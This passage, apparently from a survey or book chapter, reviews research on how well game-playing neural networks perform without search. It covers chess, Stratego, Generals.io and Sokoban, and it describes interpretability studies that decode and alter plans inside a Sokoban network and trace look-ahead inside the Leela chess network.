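Whatever happens inside a policy network, researchers can measure how well it plays when no search helps it. They usually give the result as an Elo rating, which they calculate from a player's results against other rated players. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

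1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore predicts a score of 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91 per cent.

Search has made a very large difference in Go. In DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the full program has an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of thinking per move, while its network alone has a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network, choosing each move in a single pass, was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, which did use search.

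### A chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

The best-known test of chess without search used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took ten million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, or more than 24 years of computing in total. Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates rather than to learn from reward. The largest had 270 million parameters.

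To choose a move, the program gives the network the position and each legal move in turn, about 30 on average. The network estimates the chance of winning with each move, and the program plays the one with the highest estimate. No part of the program works out what position a move leads to or how the opponent might reply.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people in Lichess blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, too few for memorisation to explain the score. The network is the kind of compact description of good chess replies that Ginsberg had doubted was possible.

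The network had some help on Lichess. Its only input is the current board, so it has no record of its earlier moves. In a won position, many moves have an estimated chance of winning close to 100 per cent, and the network could switch between different ways of winning without completing any of them, much like Jonsson and Bäckström's agent that flips the light switch for ever. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish take over when the five best moves all had estimates above 99 per cent and Stockfish also evaluated the position as won. Because the network cannot detect repeated positions, they also added a check for moves that would repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

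The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and give the network more chances to lose its advantage. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Finally, people and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.

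### The same network with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which every pair of programs played 400 games. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each in three versions. The first played the policy network's most probable move. The second applied the rules to find the position after each legal move and used the value network to choose among these positions, so it planned one move ahead. The third ran a tree search with 400 simulations.

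| Program | Policy alone | One move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search therefore added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, Leela's policy would score about 4 per cent against Leela with search. The network trained on Stockfish's evaluations was rated 2299 in this tournament. Stockfish was rated 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move, the same time it had used to produce those evaluations. The network had learned a lot from Stockfish but would score only about 9 per cent against it.

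The network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, which solved 95.6 per cent, but its tournament rating was 171 points lower. A puzzle tests only a few moves, whereas a player in a full game must avoid serious mistakes for dozens of moves.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a stronger network for Leela. Transformers often encode position in a way that gives more weight to things that are close together, but a bishop can threaten a piece at the far end of a diagonal. Their network could instead learn how each pair of squares is related. Its policy chose each move in a single pass and reached 2347 on Ruoss and colleagues' scale, with about a thirtieth of the computation of the 270-million-parameter network.

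Looking one move ahead raised the Leela network's rating by only 38 points, compared with more than 200 for AlphaZero's network. Perhaps a better policy already reflects most of what looking one move ahead would find. Planning still contributed to the Leela network's training, because it learned from 500 million games in which an earlier version of Leela searched 600 positions per move.

Monroe and Chalmers describe a chess position where search did not help. Leela had built a fortress, a defence that a stronger side cannot break through, against Stockfish. Their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 93 per cent and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as easily won. Searching more positions need not correct such a mistake if the engine misjudges all the positions where its search stops. Monroe and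 Chalmers chose this example to show their network's strengths, so it doesn't indicate how often a policy is more accurate than search.

Monroe and Chalmers also gave the network positions from a famous game in which Nigel Short marched his king up the board during an attack. It found the right move at each step. They call this long-term planning, but the moves alone can't establish that. Pengi's attack with two ice cubes also looked planned, although its logic gates computed each kick from scratch.

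### Unfamiliar positions

A search program that has the rules can work out the consequences of a move even in an unfamiliar position, whereas a policy must rely on what it learned in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how well that training carries over to unfamiliar positions. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on Ruoss and colleagues' data, but had it predict Stockfish's best move instead of estimating the value of every move. They removed all positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens. The network had no list of legal moves, so it could choose illegal ones.

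The network mostly followed the rules of chess in unfamiliar positions. All its moves were legal on ordinary positions, and at least 97 per cent were legal on the kinds of position that Mészáros and colleagues had removed from its training data. They also made up boards with as many as 15 white knights and 4 rooks, where 90 per cent of its moves were legal. In puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, it broke the rules only by moving a pinned piece, which exposes the king to check. This happened in 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pinned piece.

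Good play transferred less reliably to unfamiliar positions. The network solved 54.7 per cent of unfamiliar puzzles, close to its 58.8 per cent on ordinary ones. But on boards crowded with knights, it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2 per cent of the time.

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Unfamiliar opening moves can't fully explain the drop, because Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. Against the mixture of people and programs on Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same in both forms of chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling the pieces handicaps people too, because they also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns,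 while Stockfish searches in the same way as before.

The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It finished last against weakened versions of an engine that supports the variant. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black and only 31 as White, even though White wins by checkmate, as in standard chess, and the network had never trained for Black's goal. Capturing pieces is usually good in chess, so its training may have happened to suit Black's goal.

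These failures resemble the grid agent's fall into the pit after the pit moved. The network's input described the board but did not indicate that the goal had changed. The network was also a fairly weak player, rated about 1550 in very fast games on Lichess, so a stronger policy might adapt better. Mészáros and colleagues tested the network in matches against Stockfish but did not add search to it, which would have isolated the contribution of search more cleanly.

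### Current engine ratings

The strongest chess engines all combine a network with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on 19 April 2026, for games with 15 minutes for every 40 moves. The 757-point difference between Stockfish's rating and the searchless network's 2895 is not a reliable measure of how much search adds.

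Subtracting the network's Lichess rating from Stockfish's rating in another pool is meaningless because a rating describes a player only in relation to others in the same pool. Predicted results depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone on Lichess would not change any prediction about games there, but it would remove most of the supposed gap between the network and Stockfish. To put two pools on the same scale, players from both would have to meet often enough, under the same conditions, to establish how the ratings correspond. Even within Lichess, the network's rating differs by almost 600 points depending on whether its opponents are people or programs.

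Ratings also depend on the conditions of play. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) has separate lists for slow games, blitz and Chess960, with times adjusted to a reference processor. CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 on the Chess960 list, but this does not show that it plays Chess960 hundreds of points better than ordinary chess.

Even the order of the top engines can change from one list to another. In *Diary STC rating list*, Rebel described a Stockfish version from January 2026 as "closing in on Leela" in fast games, which implies that Leela was still ahead. Rebel also pointed out in a forum discussion, *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), that Stockfish had beaten Leela in the last six finals of TCEC, a major engine championship. Other contributors argued about whether the hardware was fair, since Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and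 Leela on graphics processors. The best estimate of what search adds therefore still comes from a comparison like Ruoss and colleagues', where the same network plays with and without search in one tournament.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where their opponent's pieces are but learn a piece's rank only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas hold'em poker.

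Hidden ranks make search difficult because they leave the current position uncertain, and because a program can't judge a bluff just by looking at where it leads. If a player advances boldly only with strong pieces, the opponent will learn to retreat, which makes it worth advancing with a weak piece now and then. But the bluff works less well the more often the player uses it. The value of a move therefore depends on what the player would have done with other pieces.

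DeepMind's DeepNash (2022), which learned Stratego by model-free reinforcement learning and played without search, avoided the problem. It ranked in the all-time top three among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. This supports the sufficiency claim in a game of long-range deception, where one might expect a player to need a plan.

Ataraxos, the later program that learned without search but used it during play, won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he could look for weaknesses between games. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, another former world champion considered this a large handicap for the program. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

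According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Ataraxos uses a separate network to generate plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces before each move. It plays out its candidate moves in each arrangement, using its policy to choose the moves that follow, and estimates how good the resulting positions are. It then performs one more training step, treating these estimates as if they came from practice games, and moves according to the adjusted policy. The adjustment applies only to the current decision. Ataraxos sets up its own pieces without search, using a network's output directly.

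The results do not show how much of this strength comes from search, because Ataraxos also had a better training method than DeepNash. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) cites an estimate that a full training run for Ataraxos would cost under $8,000, compared with millions to reproduce DeepNash's. The results do show that hidden information no longer rules out search. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) also used search in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board.

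### Real-time strategy games

Policies without search have done especially well in games where players command armies or teams in real time. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five became superhuman at Dota 2. Generals.io is a simpler test because the policy trained to play it, unlike OpenAI Five, received no hand-designed rewards for progress during a game.

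In Generals.io, players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy's general, seeing only the squares next to their own territory. Straka and colleagues entered their policy in the public rankings for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. The policy needed only a laptop CPU to run.

It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, the strongest program for the game that did not use learning. Human.exe resembles the planners that situated-action researchers criticised, although it decides again every turn. It tries about thirty plans in a fixed order and uses the first that applies, with separate algorithms for gathering an army, expanding and intercepting attacks. Its defeat is some evidence for learned policies, but a planner guided by a learned network might have done much better than a hand-written one.

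The policy does have memory, because its input includes the enemy's total army and territory over the last 512 turns and things it saw earlier, such as the position of the enemy's general. Straka and colleagues found that one part of the network seemed to track where the general might be before the player had seen it. Once the two sides had met, this part gave most weight to the correct 3-by-3 block of squares 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. They did not test whether this tracking affects the policy's choices. Even if it does, the network would only be tracking something in the present, as Pengi did with its markers.

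StarCraft, Dota and Generals.io favour policies for several reasons. Play continues whether or not a player has finished thinking, and a turn in Generals.io lasts half a second. A search would have to estimate what the enemy is hiding and consider an enormous number of actions, up to 4,761 per turn on the largest Generals.io map. Training games can also be simulated very quickly. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor, so a policy can meet a huge range of situations in training. They did not try adding search, though, and Stratego also seemed to suit policies alone until Ataraxos used search.

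### What search still adds

Agre and Chapman were satisfied with a program that played a decent game, and networks without search now play far better than that in chess, Stratego and Generals.io. This supports the sufficiency claim, even though some of these networks learned from the results of search. In chess, search most clearly helps against opponents that can exploit a single mistake, and the tests on unfamiliar boards suggest that it also helps in positions for which training has not prepared the policy.

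Part of that benefit comes from spending more computation on some moves than on others. Ruoss and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish that each spent an average of about 1.5 seconds per position. One divided the time equally among the legal moves and had a rating of 2711. The other could concentrate on the most promising moves and had a rating of 2935. A network that does the same computation in every position can't redistribute its effort in this way.

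## Planning inside a Sokoban network trained without a planner

A network with memory can get around this limit. It retains what it has computed from one turn to the next, so it can give a hard decision more computation by delaying it. One network learned to do this in the puzzle game Sokoban by walking in circles before it touched anything. Its designers trained it from reward alone and gave it no planner or model of the game. Researchers have since decoded its intended moves from its internal activity, altered them to steer it, and traced much of the computation that produces them.

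### Sokoban and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost.

Other mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a corridor has a box and a target at its far end and another target on its entrance square, with a second box beside the entrance. Pushing the second box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the first box. The player has to push the second box out of the way to keep a path open to a box that may be a dozen squares away. Jonsson and Bäckström's proof suggests that policies without search should struggle with this kind of problem.

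*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory is a grid of numbers that matches the board square for square. The main version has three layers, and each layer outputs 32 numbers per square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours with what is visible on those squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The layer also receives a rough summary of the whole grid. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Its memory carries over between ticks and between moves. A final component turns the grid into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

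Guez and colleagues trained the network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training made a move more probable if the rewards that followed were higher than the network had estimated, and less probable if they were lower. This procedure doesn't require the network to predict the next state of the board.

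### Planning-like behaviour

Guez and colleagues identified planning by an agent's behavior rather than its internal workings. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Under their three criteria, a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute.

Their network showed all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen, compared with 84 per cent for an agent that used a learned model to predict the results of its moves and 57 per cent for a network structured like a search tree. When Guez and colleagues tested the DRC on levels with seven boxes, its performance fell by 3.5 per cent, whereas the agent with the learned model had lost 34 per cent in an earlier test. A DRC trained on just 10,000 levels did 6.5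 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on. A smaller version, with one layer run once per move, did 33.5 points worse.

Explicit search still helped with the hardest levels. A nine-layer DRC solved 80 per cent of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by the smallest DRC solved 94 per cent in ten hours.

To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. It then solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found that six thinking steps raised its solve rate on such levels from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. The network thus passes Ginsberg's test for cognitive behaviour.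 In the levels that it solved only with extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The network also takes thinking time without being made to. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes "paces", walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, before the agent has done anything it can't undo. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of these early loops. In another test, whenever the agent was about to start a loop, the experimenters held it still for as long as the loop would have lasted. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path it had originally taken after the loop for 30 steps or more.

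They also trained new versions that could stand still, with a smaller penalty than for walking. These agents replaced much of their pacing with standing still, while the total time spent looping or waiting stayed about the same. Pacing therefore seems to be mostly a way to gain time to compute, though some loops may be accidents.

None of this proves that the network plans, because it might instead have learned many rules of thumb about which arrangements of boxes tend to get stuck. Extra time could help it apply such rules, because each layer passes information only to neighbouring squares and the rough summary of the grid leaves out detail. A rule such as "don't block a corridor with a box in it" would work only once information about the box had reached the entrance. An agent that applied such rules would pause, improve with more thinking time and handle extra boxes, without representing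 a sequence of moves.

### Decoding and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC to settle the question. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
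- the plans influence what it does.

This is close to the usual definition of decision-time planning, except that the predictions can come from anywhere, so the agent does not need a separate world model like MuZero's.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, which are up, down, left, right and never. They trained linear probes to read these values from the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for the square.

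The probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have computed most of the information they decoded. The decoded values, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the probe design for their own copy of the network and could predict more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the decoded plan predicted what the agent went on to do with steadily increasing accuracy.

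They then tested the agent on the corridor puzzle described above. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. That pattern could also arise if information about the far box travelled slowly through the network, but the decoded arrows showed a path growing backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the agent's plan for the nearby box changed from blocking the corridor to clearing it.

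Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows cause behaviour by changing them. They built 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then altered the network's memory to represent "never" on the squares of the short route, and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random changes of similar strength.

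| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes long path | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same, with random changes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box takes long route | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same, with random changes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random changes often worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can turn the agent away from it. Their success rates varied widely between random probes. The meaningful changes were still much more effective in every layer, so the first and third conditions have good support.

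The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct, and much of it consists of examples in which a better plan replaces a bad one. In one, the decoded plan would have pushed a box into a passage and sealed off another box, but a longer route replaced it a few ticks later. In another, the network planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. The experimenters designed the levels in these examples, and a plan can change without the network evaluating it.

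A further intervention is more convincing. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. When they added a single arrow in the second layer to represent the agent walking into the corridor, the agent usually pushed the nearby box out of the way and solved the level. The arrow represented only where the agent would walk, but it changed what the agent did with a box, so the network must in some way have detected a conflict between its plan for the box and its plan for the agent's movement.

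In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a more conventional search in the network and found none. They could not locate any estimate of how good each competing plan was. The thinking time the network needed for a level also had little relation to how many positions a standard search program had to examine to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

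### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. They could read the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers outputs 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 path channels, which represent future movements. In a box-down channel, for example, a strong signal on a square means that the agent will push a box down from there. The other 37 channels mostly show where the targets are, give the agent's next move, or have no clear meaning.

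Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the agent has made the first, then transfers it to a short-term one.

To confirm that the path channels matter, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier computation and let the network recompute it from the current board. This cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing the stored contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. The network could still start a new plan from the current board, which may be why it solved some levels.

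The network builds its plan using kernels, small grids of weights through which each square influences its neighbours. One set of kernels responds to the picture of the board and puts the first arrows beside boxes and targets. Another set extends a path forwards from a box by copying an arrow to the next square in the direction it points. A third extends a path backwards from a target by copying an arrow to the square behind it. Weaker kernels allow paths to turn corners. When a square has arrows in different directions, the strongest suppresses the rest.

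Taufeeque and colleagues traced these steps for one box in a 20-by-20 maze. The network starts one path at the box and another at the target. The path from the target soon reaches a junction, which the box could enter by moving down or right. The kernels favour straight lines, so the network keeps the "down" arrow and extends the path upwards. The path turns at a wall, continues, and runs into a second wall.

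The network marks the second wall with a strong negative signal. The kernels that extend paths carry this signal back along the path, erasing its arrows one by one. The "down" arrow at the junction weakens until it can no longer suppress the "right" arrow. The path then grows in the other direction and joins the one coming from the box.

When the researchers made the signal at the wall positive, the dead end remained and the network planned a route that appeared to go through the wall. They made the same kind of change across 512 levels, at squares where a negative signal seemed to have just erased part of a plan. The change preserved the neighbouring part of the plan in 85 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 49 per cent in short-term channels, where negative signals also have other uses.

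Once a route is in place, the network computes the agent's moves. The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so a kernel copies each box-down arrow into an agent-down channel, one square higher. Other channels pick out the arrow on the agent's square, which becomes the next move. After the move, the new positions of the agent and the box enter as input and cancel the arrow for the move just made. The network therefore tracks its place in the plan using the board, without a step counter like the one the executive has in the blocks example.

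This process resembles search in that several partial routes can exist at once and the network discards those that fail, but it compares the surviving routes crudely. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished routes for the same box, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares from the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter one. The network usually chooses short routes only because they usually connect first.

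The network therefore meets Bush and colleagues' second condition in a limited sense. It rejects routes that it predicts will hit a wall, but it doesn't calculate the value of each route and choose the best. That is enough to count as decision-time planning on their definition, but it would be a borderline case on a stricter definition that required comparing values.

### How far the findings extend

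Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and kernels in four more DRCs that they trained from different random starting points. In 2024 they had adapted the original network to larger boards and found that it could not solve a simple zigzag maze of 16 by 16 squares or more, however much computation it was allowed. Their later analysis explains this failure by showing that signals fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares without further training.

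The account still doesn't explain how the network decides which box to move first or when to switch between boxes. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which route the network picks, for no apparent reason.

A more serious limitation is that both the network and the game are unusually well suited to this kind of planning. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so a path on the board can grow as a path in memory. Sokoban also provides obvious starting points at both ends of a path. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the network solved only 74 per cent of levels, and a simpler version of it did not benefit comparably from thinking time.

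In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also decoded long-range plans from a network with no memory, which had learned to build its plan from scratch at every step. It solved 59 per cent of medium levels, compared with the DRC's 77 per cent. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

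### Which situated-action claims the network affects

The DRC plans before it acts, so its success does not show that an agent can play Sokoban well without decision-time planning. From the outside, it had looked like excellent evidence for the sufficiency claim, because it has no search procedure and never trained on the results of search, and Bush and colleagues note that agents of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban. Other learned policies whose internal workings are less well understood, such as the one for Generals.io, might also plan. This doubt doesn't apply to Pengi or Blockhead, because their designers specified every gate.

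The evidence also weakens the no-model claim, though less. The kernels encode where a push will take a box, and the negative signals encode that a box can't enter a wall. Changing the signal at a wall changes the plan, so the network uses these predictions to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model, a model of how each action changes the state of the game. Nobody has found the network simulating whole future boards. It seems to predict only what it needs for its routes, which is what Agre and Chapman would have wanted from any internal model. One network's use of a partial model also doesn't show that every good Sokoban player needs one.

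The evidence for the deictic claim is mixed. Like Pengi, the network keeps no record for each numbered box, since an arrow applies to whichever box is on the square. This may help explain why it handles seven boxes after training on four. But each arrow is tied to a fixed square, whereas Pengi's "the bee I am attacking" is defined by its relation to the player.

The plan-as-resource claim is the best supported, because the experimenters changed both the circumstances and the plan partway through a task. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually replaced it with a better one and followed that. These interventions show that the plan affects what the agent does, but the agent isn't bound to it. A classical planner replans only after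 its executive signals a failure, whereas the DRC revises its plan as part of the same computation that selects each move.

Constant revision has a drawback. In one level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps right, went back to the start and then set off left. In another, it tried endlessly to put two boxes on the same target. Jonsson and Bäckström's light-switch agent has a similar problem.

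The network can also stick with a plan for too long. Bush and colleagues removed walls to open shorter routes after the agent had started, and in two of five examples the network kept to the old route. It adapted in all five examples where they added a wall. Five hand-picked levels of each kind can't establish a rate, but the difference recalls Agre's complaint that an executive can notice when a plan is failing but not when there is a better alternative.

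## Look-ahead inside chess networks

The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone, but it could build its plan in memory and take extra turns to finish it. The policy network of the chess engine Leela must choose each move in a single pass. Several groups have looked inside this network for signs of future moves.

Leela's developers trained the network to match the results of tree searches. Look-ahead inside it is therefore evidence about whether a network that imitates search runs a smaller search internally, but not about what model-free training produces.

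### A knight sacrifice

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. For each of the board's 64 squares, the network keeps a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that pass information between squares. The final score of a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers therefore guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

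In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn can take it. Black has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. Without it, White would have little reason to give the knight away.

They wanted puzzles like this one, in which a quick judgement is likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, assigned a probability of more than 10 per cent to any move the player had to find. They also required the large network to assign at least 50 per cent to each of those moves, and the small network to assign at least 50 per cent to the opponent's reply, so that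 there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

The main test was activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one input into its processing of another. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that stopped the large network from favoring the winning move but hardly affected the small network. In the knight puzzle the change is on h6, presumably because a piece there would block the rook's check. They ran the large network on the changed position and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original position, replaced the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones, and ran the remaining layers as usual. If the winning move became much less probable, the original activations for that square had held information the network needed.

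In the early layers, replacing the numbers for h6 did the most damage, as expected, since the two positions differ there. In the middle layers the important square was h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands on the current move.

The same sequence appeared in the average across the whole set. Jenner and colleagues measured the damage in log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a move with probability p. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

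An attention head in layer 12 appears to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A head has a weight for every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all. Setting the weight that links these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so the network must either have other routes for this information or not always need it.

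Other heads link squares that a particular type of piece, such as a rook, could move between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing information from the square where the rook would land to any square except the one it would come from. They did the same for other pieces, using puzzles whose lines continued beyond the third move. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for the wrong type of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

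Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the first move's target square. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

The patching result alone might have a simpler explanation. The network could mark h4 as a good square for a rook without representing a move to it, much as one of Pengi's operators found the cube that a sliding cube was going to hit. The blocking experiment is harder to explain this way, because the choice of first move depended on what one particular piece would do from a square it had not yet reached. This dependence is in effect a prediction of what the player's own moves would lead to, so it counts against the no-model claim for these positions. It does not fully explain how the network looks ahead, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether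 the network compares one line with another.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe predicted that move only slightly better than a probe trained on a random network. The limit of the network's look-ahead therefore seems to be about seven moves.

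How much a later move matters depends heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz sorted puzzles by which of their moves end on the same square. In the knight puzzle, the first two moves both end on g6 and the third ends elsewhere. The layer 12 head matters most in puzzles of this kind, especially those that end in checkmate. When all three moves end on different squares, no single head matters much. The layer 12 head also responds to the same arrangement later in a line. For instance, if the player gives up a second piece on the third move, the head can link the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third.

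This finding is consistent with both planning and pattern matching. A general method for looking ahead would plausibly reuse one mechanism at several points in a line of play. But a search would apply the same procedure to any move, so a head that responds mainly to one arrangement of captures looks more like a learned pattern for sacrifices than like part of a search. Cruz concedes that the results cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

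Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines of play. The test required positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and strongly favoured one reply and one follow-up after each. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met these and several other conditions. Patching the square of the follow-up in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, as expected if the network compares them.

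The effects were fairly small, however, and each of the four puzzle types in the main results had only 36 to 111 examples. A more basic problem is that the move probabilities sum to 1, so when two moves have most of the probability, anything that makes one less probable tends to make the other more probable, even if nothing in the network compares them.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

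Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which the network does not play the right move even though look-ahead leads to it. They found these puzzles by reading out the network's preferred moves layer by layer. They took the network's internal values after a given layer, switched off the contributions of all later layers, and passed the result to the part of the network that computes move probabilities. The readout shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

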